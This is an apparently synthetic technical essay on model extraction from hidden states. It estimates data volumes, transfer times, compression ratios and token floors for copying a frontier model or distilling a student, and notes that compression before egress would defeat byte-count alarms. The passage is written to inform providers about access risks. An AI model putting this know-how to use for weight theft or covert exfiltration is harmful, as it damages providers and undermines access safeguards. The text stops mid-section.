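# Copying a frontier model from its hidden states: how much data it would take and whether the provider would notice

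## Hidden states, distillation and the kind of access at issue

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can send it inputs but does not own it. Most research on the subject concerns copying from outputs, such as the labels a classifier returns or the text a chatbot writes. Copying may also be possible when a company lets outside researchers study the numbers that a closed language model computes internally. A closed model is one whose weights (the billions of numbers fixed during training) stay on the company's own machines. A thief, here someone who uses access to a model to train a rival without permission, could want the same internal numbers to copy the model. Nobody appears to have documented a theft of this kind, so anyone judging an access programme has to estimate the risk from how models work and from experiments run for other purposes.

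### From a token to its hidden states

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which a model might split into "com", "put" and "ation". Today's large language models are nearly all transformers, and a transformer starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token. The length of that list is the model's width, d. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the depth, L. In each layer an attention step brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens, a feed-forward network does further computation on each list separately, and the layer adds the result to what came in:

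new hidden state = old hidden state + the layer's update

The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, also call it a residual-stream activation. One token therefore has L hidden states of d numbers each. Closed providers do not publish these figures, so Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, is a convenient reference. It has 126 layers and a width of 16,384.

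After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This produces the logits, one score for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, a sampling rule picks one token, and the process repeats for the next token.

A customer who buys text sees only the token the model picks at each step. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each pick carries at most 17 bits of information, and usually far less because most next tokens are fairly predictable. Someone who sees the logits learns how the model scored every token, and can also work out the model's width, d. Every set of logits comes from multiplying d numbers by the same matrix, so the sets can vary in only d independent directions, however large the vocabulary. Someone who collects enough sets can find the width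 by counting those directions. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) name this leak as a risk of giving evaluators log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities computed from the logits). They cite Carlini and colleagues, who demonstrated it in 2024.

Hidden states are the intermediate results of a model's layers. An attacker who has them can see what the model had computed after layer 10, layer 40 and so on, and can correct a copy at each of those points instead of only at the output. Engineers call this intermediate supervision. The output text alone doesn't show how the model produced it, because two models can write the same sentence through different internal computations.

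### Distillation, with and without permission

Distillation is training one model, the student, on what another model, the teacher, produces. In activation-level distillation, the student also has to match the teacher's hidden states.

Companies routinely distill their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of frontier developers, lists the usual reasons: a smaller student costs less to run, answers faster and can fit on a phone or laptop. The dispute is over distilling another developer's model without permission. The Forum reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for copying that is often covert and often breaks the developer's terms of use. In 2025, for example, OpenAI alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models from their text output. Developers have a commercial reason to object, but the Forum's stated concern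 is safety. A student may learn a skill such as writing attack code from its teacher without learning much of the teacher's tendency to refuse to misuse it.

According to the Forum, authorised distillers may train on the teacher's inner activations, whereas adversarial ones often have only its outputs. A provider that sent raw hidden states to outside researchers would let any thief among them train on activations too.

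A thief with access to the teacher's hidden states is still worse off than the owner, because the thief doesn't have the teacher's weights. The owner can run the teacher on any amount of text, record any layer without risk of discovery, and start the student as a cut-down copy of the teacher. The thief has to find a student elsewhere and request every hidden state through the provider's systems, where the provider can count the requests. Published distillation experiments mostly describe the owner's situation, so their results should be read as somewhat optimistic about what a thief could achieve.

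### What providers sell and what researchers ask for

Closed providers sell text, sometimes with log-probabilities, which has long limited what outsiders can study. Bucknall and Trager sorted 66 AI safety papers, published between 2020 and early 2023, by how the researchers had accessed the models. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on a provider's API alone. Fourteen studied models built by the researchers' own organisation, nine used open models and two used a mix of sources. The sample is small and now old, but the reason for the pattern has not changed. Interpretability work needs activations, which are easy to get for open models (which anyone can run, or reach through a hosted research platform) and hard to get for closed ones.

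Proposals for closing this gap usually define levels of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to define it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) that draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It adopts the same three levels but differs from Charnock and colleagues on hidden states.

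| Level | Model access, in outline | Hidden states in Charnock and colleagues | Hidden states in Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and text output | None | None |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Adds log-probabilities, sampling controls and fine-tuning | Absent from the list for this level | Selected activations |
| AL3, "white-box" | Adds activations and gradients | Full access | Full access, together with the weights |

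Charnock and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about AL2, the middle level. Their general survey of access methods counts viewing activations as grey-box access, but their list for AL2 omits it. A provider that announces AL2 access therefore hasn't specified whether researchers will see hidden states. The top level, AL3, is ambiguous in a different way. Under the RUSI version, an evaluator at AL3 can read the weights, and someone who steals the weights doesn't need distillation. The troublesome case is a provider that shows hidden states but withholds the weights, believing this keeps the model safe.

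Neither paper works through that case. In their table of risks, Hurel and colleagues rate model theft as high for anyone who can read a model's internals and medium for anyone who can only query it. But they base the high rating on direct theft of the weights and list distillation only under querying, so neither entry covers a researcher who reads activations and trains a student model on them. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes a model easier to reverse engineer. They add that the risk falls if researchers work through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers. Such an interface protects the parameters, but it doesn't necessarily stop researchers from copying the activations.

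Most of what frontier companies give outsiders today is still text. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes letting outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and to the raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. That is generous by past standards, but a chain of thought is also text.

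Since autumn 2026, the companies have given outside evaluators more access. The evaluation group Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model come too late and that evaluators need the access an employee has. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first "embedded" evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to internal systems in October. Such access could well include activations, since a laboratory's own interpretability staff depend on them.

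OpenAI's arrangement is the most explicit. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire, which will place researchers inside OpenAI to "analyze model internals", in the company's words (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The Goodfire agreement makes that statement look out of date, or about to be. Mowshowitz remarks that the agreement resembles contract work for OpenAI, whose own researchers are the main audience for the findings. Under either description, the researchers study the data inside OpenAI. No frontier provider appears to run a service that lets outside researchers download the hidden states of a closed flagship model, which is the kind of access that would expose the provider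 to large-scale activation-level distillation.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff might carry proprietary information to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from serving two laboratories at once. Those precautions suit secrets that a person can remember, whereas hidden states would leave as very large files.

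### What a thief might want

The size of the files needed depends on the thief's aim. The most ambitious aim is to recover the weights, which would give the thief the provider's model itself, without any safeguards outside it. A less ambitious aim is to build a general student, a new model about as good as the teacher across tasks. The least ambitious is to transfer one skill to a model the thief already owns.

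Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguished these aims in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. They worked mainly with image classifiers, but their definitions apply here too. An exact extraction reproduces every weight. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original on every input, even if its weights differ. A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original on a chosen range of inputs, including where the original is wrong. A copy with high task accuracy gets the right answers at least as often as the original, but need not make the same mistakes.

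Many kinds of network cannot be extracted exactly from inputs and outputs alone, because different sets of weights can produce the same output for every input. For example, the common ReLU activation passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the neurons within a layer does not change the output either. A thief cannot tell which of these equivalent versions the provider holds, but has no reason to care because they all behave identically.

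Functional equivalence is the goal worth pursuing, but it too is infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. Finding those inputs takes on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. With 8-bit coordinates (p = 256) and k = 10, the network has a width of only 30, but copying it takes around 10^24 queries. Jagielski and colleagues also cite a proof that, for deep random networks, the number of examples that ordinary training methods need for a faithful copy can grow exponentially with depth.

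These results assume that the thief sees only inputs and outputs. According to the paper, functionally equivalent extraction becomes practical once that assumption fails, as in an attack that measured a chip's power consumption while it ran a network. Access to hidden states also breaks the assumption. With the hidden states before and after every layer, the thief can treat a 126-layer model as 126 separate one-layer problems, and much of the difficulty that comes from depth should disappear. The other difficulty remains, because if part of a layer responds only to rare inputs and the thief's tokens never include them, the hidden states will show little or no trace of that part.

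The two remaining aims require only matched performance, which Jagielski and colleagues rank as the easiest goal. The student can differ from the teacher in width and depth and can disagree with it on many inputs. A thief who wants only one skill also needs a narrower range of inputs. The Frontier Model Forum names mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding with tools, and the interpretation of images among the likely targets. A company whose own model performs well on everything except long programming tasks would have little reason to collect hidden states for poetry. Copying a single skill seems the most likely aim for a serious competitor, if only because anyone able to train a student at frontier scale probably has a decent model already.

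The estimate for each aim starts with the number of tokens whose hidden states the thief must collect. Multiplying that number by the number of layers recorded, the width and the bytes used to store each value gives the egress, which is the volume of data that must leave the provider's systems. The provider then needs to know how far this volume exceeds what an honest interpretability project would request, because a theft no larger than ordinary research would be very hard to detect by volume alone.

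## How many bytes one token's hidden states take

The size of a token's hidden states depends on four numbers, all of which the provider knows:

bytes per token = layers returned × width × bytes per number × sites read per layer

A site is a point inside a layer where someone records the model's numbers. The hidden state at the end of the layer is one site, and the output of the attention step is another. Large models commonly use BF16, a format that spends 16 bits (2 bytes) on each number. For the reference model, Llama 3.1 405B, one site in every layer comes to

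126 × 16,384 × 2 × 1 = 4,128,768 bytes

or about 4.13 MB per token. One layer alone comes to 32.8 KB.

English text takes about 4 bytes per token, so the hidden states from all layers are about a million times larger than the text, and those from one layer are about 8,000 times larger. A short novel of 100,000 tokens takes 400 KB as text and 413 GB as hidden states from all layers.

Logits fall in between. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), so a full set of logits takes about 257 KB at 2 bytes each, nearly eight times the size of the final hidden state from which the model computes them. DeepSeek trained a single student on the logits of more than ten teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes storing full logits as prohibitive even on disk, so DeepSeek saved each teacher's last hidden state and multiplied it by the teacher's output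 matrix when the student needed the logits.

An outside researcher wouldn't normally have that matrix. Still, a provider that considers logits too sensitive to release should be at least as careful with the final hidden state, even though it is smaller.

### Why a bigger model can have smaller hidden states

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the size of the hidden states. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer's feed-forward network consists of many separate "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. Adding experts adds parameters without making the hidden state any wider. DeepSeek-V3, which Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, describe, has 671 billion parameters but only 61 layers and a width of about 7,000. Its successor DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 61 layers and a width of 7,168:

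61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes

V4-Pro's hidden states take about 0.87 MB per token, or 14.3 KB per layer. This is about a fifth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, even though V4-Pro has four times as many parameters. If a closed flagship model is a mixture of experts like V4-Pro, figures based on Llama could be several times too high.

The term "hidden state" can also be ambiguous, as it is for V4-Pro. This model carries four lists of 7,168 numbers per token from layer to layer, instead of the usual one. Each layer mixes the four into a single list, processes it, and feeds the result back into all four. A provider would send 0.87 MB per token if it returned only the mixed list from each layer, and 3.5 MB if it returned all four. An access agreement for this kind of model needs to specify which of these the provider will return.

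### Checking the formula against stored data

Interpretability teams have saved hidden states on a large scale, so it is possible to compare the formula with real disk usage. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, recorded activations from Google's open Gemma 2 models in order to train sparse autoencoders, small networks that split hidden states into interpretable features. They used 4 bytes per number and report that 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB. (A tebibyte, or TiB, is about 10 per cent larger than a terabyte.) The model's width is 3,584, so the formula gives

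8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 TB ≈ 104 TiB

They report about 17 PiB for three sites in every layer of both the 2B and 9B models. The formula gives about 18 PiB if every site is as wide as the hidden state. Both estimates are a few per cent high, which is close enough for planning.

*TIDE* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second check, from engineers who had a commercial reason to save hidden states. They worked on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model verifies them all at once. Their draft model learns from hidden states taken from three layers of the large model. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model of width 2,880, *TIDE* calculates 2,880 × 3 × 2 = 17,280 bytes per token, using 2 bytes for each value.

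They also list the disk space an existing training method needs to store the hidden states for a whole dataset: 4.66 TB for gpt-oss-120b, 6.63 TB for Qwen3-235B and 13.26 TB for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.3 70B needs twice as much space as the larger Qwen3-235B because its hidden states are twice as wide (8,192 numbers against 4,096).

### Layers, sites and precision

A provider can most easily change the amount of data per token by choosing how many layers to return. Returning only every tenth layer of Llama, for example, cuts it roughly tenfold. Returning more than the hidden state from each layer increases it. Lieberum and colleagues recorded the attention output, the feed-forward output and the hidden state in each layer, and doing the same for Llama would raise the total from 4.13 MB to 12.4 MB per token.

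Some sites are wider than the hidden state, so the formula has to use the site's own width there. In V4-Pro, each token passes through seven experts per layer, and each expert computes 3,072 numbers internally. Recording all of them would produce 21,504 numbers per layer for each token, three times the hidden state's width.

Precision matters less, but a thief can reduce it to save space with little loss. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 bytes per number, which is more than necessary. When DeepSeek-V3 sends activations to experts on other machines, it uses FP8, an 8-bit format, which halves the traffic compared with BF16. Zhao and colleagues kept BF16 for the results coming back, where accuracy mattered more. They also tried a logarithmic format for the output that a layer adds to the hidden state, in models of around 7 billion parameters. With 10 bits per number, training went about as well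 as with BF16. They didn't adopt the format because converting numbers during live communication could add 50 to 100 per cent to the overhead. Someone saving files for later use could accept that delay.

The hidden states from all of Llama's layers would take 2.58 MB per token at 10 bits per number, or 2.06 MB at 8 bits. These experiments tested training and communication inside a model, not distillation from saved hidden states, but a student that only has to approximate its teacher should tolerate at least as much rounding.

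### How far compression could go

Rounding shrinks each number separately. Using patterns across numbers saves more, and most of the evidence for this comes from work on the attention cache (also called the KV cache). For each token, a transformer also computes two other lists of numbers in every layer, the keys and the values, and stores them in this cache to use when it processes later tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, the cache takes 516 KB per token, exactly an eighth of the size of the hidden states from all layers. It reaches 66.1 GB at 128,000 tokens of context, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, so engineers have worked hard to shrink it.

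*KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (Staniszewski and Łańcucki, 2025) adapts the approach behind JPEG images. The method uses a sample of about 200,000 tokens to find the directions in which the cached numbers vary most. It then assigns many bits to those directions and few or none to the rest, and applies ordinary lossless compression to the result. The preparation takes minutes on one GPU, and the model doesn't change.

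Compressing the caches of three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters about twentyfold kept their scores within one point of the originals on all the main tests. Scores fell more on harder tasks. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on a set of coding problems went from 36.7 to 36.5 with roughly tenfold compression and to 31.6 with about twentyfold. Llama 3.3 70B's score on a mathematics test went from 75.6 to 74.4 at tenfold and 72.6 at twentyfold, though these differences are small enough to be partly noise. At the highest setting, nominally 64-fold, one 8-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its score in school mathematics, but its accuracy at looking up items in a long text fell from 99.8 to 59.5 per cent.

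More recently, *The KV-Surgeon* (2026) also found that the effect of compression on accuracy depends on the task. As compression rose from fivefold to a hundredfold, accuracy fell from 71.1 to 65.5 per cent in one set of results and from 71.8 to 48.4 per cent in another.

None of these experiments compressed raw hidden states and then trained a student on them. Hidden states probably compress well too, because the model computes keys and values directly from them, and because each layer only adds an update, so neighbouring layers hold much of the same information. *MemOnce* (2026) offers a little direct evidence. Its model stores final-layer hidden states as a long-term memory, and keeping them for only one token in eight lowered accuracy from 0.5280 to 0.5255. But that model learned to work with the reduced memory, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary model.

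Lieberum and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. Replacing hidden states with imperfect reconstructions consistently worsened the model's text predictions more than replacing attention or feed-forward outputs did, probably because every later layer depends on the hidden state. But they ran the original model on these reconstructions. A thief would use the hidden states as training targets, where small errors may well average out over many tokens.

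A provider should therefore plan on tenfold compression and treat twentyfold as plausible. At twentyfold, all 126 layers of Llama would take about 206 KB per token, less than one uncompressed set of logits.

Compression reduces a thief's network traffic only if it happens before the data is sent. If the provider's service sends plain 16-bit numbers, the full volume crosses the network, and the thief can compress it only after it arrives. A thief who can run code on the provider's machines can compress the data before it leaves. The provider may also compress the data itself to save bandwidth. An alarm set for the uncompressed size would then miss most of the copying. Counting tokens and layers avoids this problem because compression changes neither number.

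### From bytes to transfer time

Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is 8 bits, so a link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 GB per second at best. The time to move the data is

time = tokens × bytes per token ÷ bytes per second

The table applies this to one billion tokens, a round number for comparison and not an estimate of how many tokens a theft would need. Unless otherwise noted, the rows are for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per number.

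| Data returned | Per token | Per billion tokens | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 bytes | 4 GB | 3 seconds |
| Hidden states, one layer | 32.8 KB | 33 TB | 7 hours |
| Hidden states, all layers, compressed twentyfold | 206 KB | 206 TB | 46 hours |
| Full logits | 257 KB | 257 TB | 57 hours |
| Hidden states, all layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.87 MB | 0.87 PB | 8 days |
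| Hidden states, all layers, 8 bits per number | 2.06 MB | 2.06 PB | 19 days |
| Hidden states, all layers | 4.13 MB | 4.13 PB | 38 days |
| Three sites in every layer | 12.4 MB | 12.4 PB | 115 days |

These times assume that the link runs constantly at full speed and carries nothing else. A faster link shortens them in proportion, so at 200 gigabits per second, 38 days becomes about two. Disk speed may then be the limit. Park and colleagues had a link of that speed, which can carry about 25 GB per second, but their shared storage wrote only 564 MB per second from a single source and 1.47 GB per second from eight simultaneous sources. At the single-source rate, saving 4.13 PB would take 85 days.

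The model's speed also limits how fast hidden states can be copied. A 10-gigabit link can carry all of Llama's hidden states for only about 300 tokens per second. Park and colleagues measured 6,000 to 7,000 tokens per second from gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model, on four GPUs. A provider's servers could therefore easily produce hidden states from all layers faster than the link could carry them. If the thief took only one layer per token, the same link could carry hidden states for about 38,000 tokens per second, and the limit would probably be the model's speed instead of the network's.

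## The fewest tokens that could determine the weights

A thief who wants the provider's own weights has to solve for them. Each parameter is an unknown, and each number in a hidden state gives at most one equation. The counting floor is the number of tokens needed to get as many equations as unknowns. With fewer tokens, many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, so the thief cannot tell which set is the provider's.

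A dense transformer sends every token through all of its parameters. In the standard design, each layer has four attention matrices of d × d numbers and a feed-forward network with two matrices of d × 4d numbers. That makes 4d² + 8d² = 12d² parameters per layer, so

parameters ≈ 12 × L × d²

hidden-state numbers per token = L × d

counting floor = (12 × L × d²) ÷ (L × d) = 12 × d tokens

Llama 3.1 405B differs from the standard design in that its key and value matrices are smaller and its feed-forward network has three matrices. But 12 × 126 × 16,384² is about 406 billion, very close to its real parameter count. Its counting floor is 12 × 16,384 = 196,608 tokens, about the length of two short novels. At 4.13 MB per token, the hidden states for that much text take up 812 GB.

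Llama's weights also take about 812 GB. The two sizes must match, because at the floor the thief holds as many numbers as the model has parameters, and both files store each number in 16 bits. Returning fewer layers per token therefore raises the floor in tokens but not in bytes. A thief who received one layer per token instead of 126 would need at least 24.8 million tokens, whose hidden states would also total 812 GB.

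Rounding the hidden states doesn't reduce the amount of data needed either. 8-bit numbers carry half as much information as 16-bit ones, so the thief would need twice as many to determine every weight to 16 bits. A thief content with 8-bit weights could halve the total. A customer who sees only text gets at most 17 bits per token, and so would need at least 380 billion tokens to determine the 16-bit weights. These minimums don't apply to a thief who only wants a student model that performs as well as the teacher.

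### Solving one layer at a time

Hidden states from every layer split the 406 billion unknowns into 126 separate problems of about 3.2 billion each. Because the thief has each layer's true input, an error in solving one layer doesn't spread to the others.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves how many inputs are enough to determine the weights of a simpler kind of network, with and without its hidden layers visible. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a fixed activation function. If that function is smooth and reversible, anyone who sees the layer's output can undo it, which leaves linear equations with d + 1 unknowns for each output number. For almost any choice of inputs, one more input than the network's greatest width is then enough, however deep the network is. With only the final outputs visible,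 the proof requires twice as many inputs as the network has parameters, plus one. For a plain network with Llama's width and depth, that means 16,385 inputs with hidden layers visible and about 68 billion without. Counting unknowns against equations also gives a minimum of 16,385 for such a network, so that minimum can be reached in exact arithmetic.

The results for other networks are weaker. No finite set of inputs identifies a ReLU network exactly, because two networks can agree on every tested input and differ in a narrow gap between those inputs. Sarangi and colleagues can therefore guarantee only an approximate copy. The number of inputs this takes grows with the number of parameters even when the hidden layers are visible, though seeing them reduces that number by a factor of roughly the network's depth.

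They also analyse attention on its own. Each attention layer runs several computations, called heads, in parallel and adds up their results. For width d and h heads, d × (2h + 1) + 1 well-chosen inputs are enough to determine the weights. Llama has 128 heads, which gives about 4.2 million inputs of up to 129 tokens each. Fewer might be enough, since the theorem doesn't show that this many are necessary. But the proof leaves out feed-forward networks and normalisation (the rescaling of hidden states between steps), which real language models have.

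The gain was much smaller in Sarangi and colleagues' experiments than in the theory. They predicted properties of small networks, such as test accuracy, from the networks' responses to a set of inputs. Using the hidden layers as well as the outputs often halved the number of inputs needed to predict these properties equally well.

### Obstacles to reaching the floor

The count assumes that every number in a hidden state adds a new equation. If the hidden states hardly vary in some direction, they give little information about the weights that act on that direction. The evidence on how serious this is is mixed. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports that the queries, keys and values in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model have a low "stable rank" in every layer. Stable rank is the total variation divided by the variation in the strongest direction,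 so one dominant direction can make it low even when the others still vary.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses a different measure, effective rank, on 10 million activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank is around 60 per cent of the width for attention outputs and around 90 per cent for hidden states. A thief who reads hidden states would therefore lose only a modest amount to missing directions. The result also suggests that hidden states may compress less well than the attention cache.

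Attention is a bigger obstacle because a layer's output for one token depends on all the earlier tokens, and the layer adds its heads' contributions together before outputting them. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives a procedure that separates the heads and recovers them exactly. It takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries for H heads and width d, or about 137 billion for a single attention layer of Llama's dimensions. Each query returns only one number, whereas a hidden state contains 16,384, so a thief with hidden states could need far fewer queries.

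But Kim and Kim also assume that the attacker can feed any vectors into the attention layer and receive exact answers. They extend the single-head result of *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), which warns that its setting is simplified and has no immediate implications.

Ordinary users cannot feed in arbitrary vectors, because text enters a model as tokens from a fixed list. A researcher who is allowed to edit hidden states while the model runs, as interpretability researchers often do, has access much closer to that of the attacker in these proofs. A provider should therefore treat permission to edit hidden states as a larger concession than permission to read them.

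If the thief can't choose the inputs, there are almost no theoretical guarantees. Kim and Kim list an earlier algorithm that learns to imitate attention from random examples, but the exponent in its running time grows with the cube of the number of heads. For 128 heads, the cube is about two million. This is a worst-case bound, and ordinary training often succeeds without a theoretical guarantee. Still, a thief who trains a layer until its outputs match can't be sure that its weights are the right ones.

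Rounding makes the equations approximate. In Kim and Kim's analysis, the error in the recovered weights is at most some multiple of the error in the outputs, but no single multiple works for all models.

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, measured the effect on feed-forward networks taken from open language models. They chose the inputs and tried to recover the weights from the outputs. When the target ran in high-precision arithmetic, copies of six layers of a Qwen model had a median output error below one part in 100,000. In four tests at the lower precisions common in practice, the median error was between 0.3 and 4.6 per cent, and no copy reproduced every stored weight. Errors of that size might not matter much in one layer, but a thief would have to join 126 such copies, and each would receive the errors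 of those before it.

A milder difficulty is that different weights can compute the same function, as when two neurons are swapped. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that mathematicians have a complete list of such equivalences for some simple networks, but that ReLU networks can have further hidden ones. Attention has equivalences too, because the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, so no amount of data can determine them separately. Such equivalences make the search harder, because averaging two correct solutions whose neurons are ordered differently usually gives a bad one.

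### Mixture-of-experts models

The floor is higher for a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more parameters than 12 × L × d² but still supplies only L × d numbers per token. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, dividing the parameters by layers × width gives

1.6 trillion ÷ (61 × 7,168) ≈ 3.7 million tokens

The rule for dense models would have given only 86,000 tokens. The hidden states for 3.7 million tokens take up 3.2 TB, which is again the size of the weights at 16 bits.

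This total is too low if some experts receive few tokens. Each expert in V4-Pro has about 66 million parameters, in three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072. A token that passes through the expert supplies at most 7,168 equations, so at least 9,216 tokens have to reach it. If the expert handles one token in 10,000, the thief must collect about 92 million tokens of ordinary text, or 81 TB if every layer is recorded. Text on the right subject might reach the expert more often, but the thief would first have to find out which subject that is. The thief also has to work out the routing, because the hidden states contain only the sum of the chosen experts' outputs and don't show which experts were chosen.

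### What researchers have recovered

Researchers have extracted weights from commercial language models, but only those of the last matrix, which turns the final hidden state into logits. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this with OpenAI's permission, using only its public API. The API returned log-probabilities for a few top tokens and let customers raise or lower any token's score, a feature called logit bias. The researchers used both to reconstruct full sets of logits, from which they calculated the model's width and the matrix itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

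Extracting the whole matrix cost about $4 in queries for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Carlini and colleagues measured only the width, which cost $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence Carlini and colleagues suggested was to forbid requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, because the combination made the attack about ten times cheaper.

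In Llama 3.1 405B, the corresponding matrix has 2.1 billion parameters, or half a per cent of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because the computation before the last matrix is nonlinear. Hidden states would help a thief even with this one matrix, because someone who had both the final hidden state and the logits would know the matrix's input and output, which would remove the ambiguity over coordinates.

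Work on the inner layers has so far used small models or isolated parts of models. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026), Hasan and Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology attacked feed-forward networks inside small image classifiers. They used 8,193 chosen inputs to recover the approximate directions of the first matrix's rows, then fitted the remaining parameters with further queries. When they replaced the original network with their copy, the classifier gave the same answer as before on more than 92 per cent of images.

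Rounding the outputs or adding noise weakened the attack at first, but Hasan and Vassilev restored most of its accuracy by adjusting how they measured, so a provider shouldn't rely on a little noise for protection. But the number of inputs needed grows with the square of the width, and the same measurement would take 537 million inputs at Llama's width.

Like Shi and Fu, they assume direct access to one feed-forward network. Shi and Fu say nobody has yet worked out how to obtain such a network's responses from a model's final output. Hidden states recorded just before and just after the feed-forward network would supply those responses, so a provider has reason to be cautious about returning hidden states from several points in each layer.

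The closest thing to a full recovery of weights from activations comes from research on secure inference, in which a customer and a provider run a model jointly without the customer revealing the prompt or the provider revealing the weights. To save time, some of these systems show the customer the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication in shuffled order. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered the weights of Pythia-70m and GPT-2 despite the shuffling, using queries that would cost less than a dollar at commercial prices.

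The copies were imperfect. GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 21.1 in the original to 47.9 in the copy. After at most six minutes of further training, it fell to 21.2.

Li and colleagues used 16 times the theoretical minimum number of queries because nearly identical activations magnify numerical errors. Sixteen times the minimum for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 3.1 million tokens and 13 TB, but the same multiple probably doesn't apply. Li and colleagues had the inputs and outputs of every matrix, which gives linear equations, whereas a hidden state at the end of a layer shows only the combined effect of several matrices. They also report that recovery becomes less accurate as models grow, and Llama 3.1 405B is more than 3,000 times larger than GPT-2. No published work appears to have recovered a whole transformer of even a few billion parameters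 from its activations.

### Why compression methods need so few tokens

Engineers often shrink a model by rounding or removing its weights one layer at a time. They run a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model and adjust each layer so that its outputs on that sample stay close to the original ones. A few hundred thousand tokens, about Llama's counting floor, are often enough even for very large models. These compression methods may therefore seem to show that a few hundred thousand tokens could determine the weights.

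However, the engineers start from the original weights and use the calibration set only to help decide which small changes do the least damage. If the sample contains no legal Latin, for example, the weights that matter for legal Latin stay close to their original values, and the compressed model can still process it. A thief who collected hidden states for the same sample would not have the original values and could not work out those weights from the data.

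## How far hidden states cut the tokens a student needs

The counting floor doesn't apply to a thief who only wants a student as good as the teacher. What matters is how many tokens the student needs to learn from, and how far that number falls when the thief has hidden states as well as outputs. The gain factor, g, measures the saving:

g = tokens needed with outputs alone ÷ tokens needed with outputs and hidden states

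If a student trained only on the teacher's outputs needs 100 billion tokens to reach a given quality, and one that also matches the teacher's hidden states needs 25 billion to reach the same quality, then g, the ratio of the two, is 4.

Hardly anyone measures g directly. Researchers usually report either training time or the difference in test scores after a fixed number of tokens, and neither converts easily into g. The students they train on outputs alone also tend to learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which a customer who buys text doesn't get. Hidden states would therefore probably help a thief who could otherwise get only text somewhat more than these studies suggest.

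### How a student learns from hidden states

In ordinary distillation, the training procedure compares the student's next-token probabilities with the teacher's. The size of the mismatch is the output loss, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. Activation-level distillation adds a second term:

total loss = output loss + α × hidden-state loss

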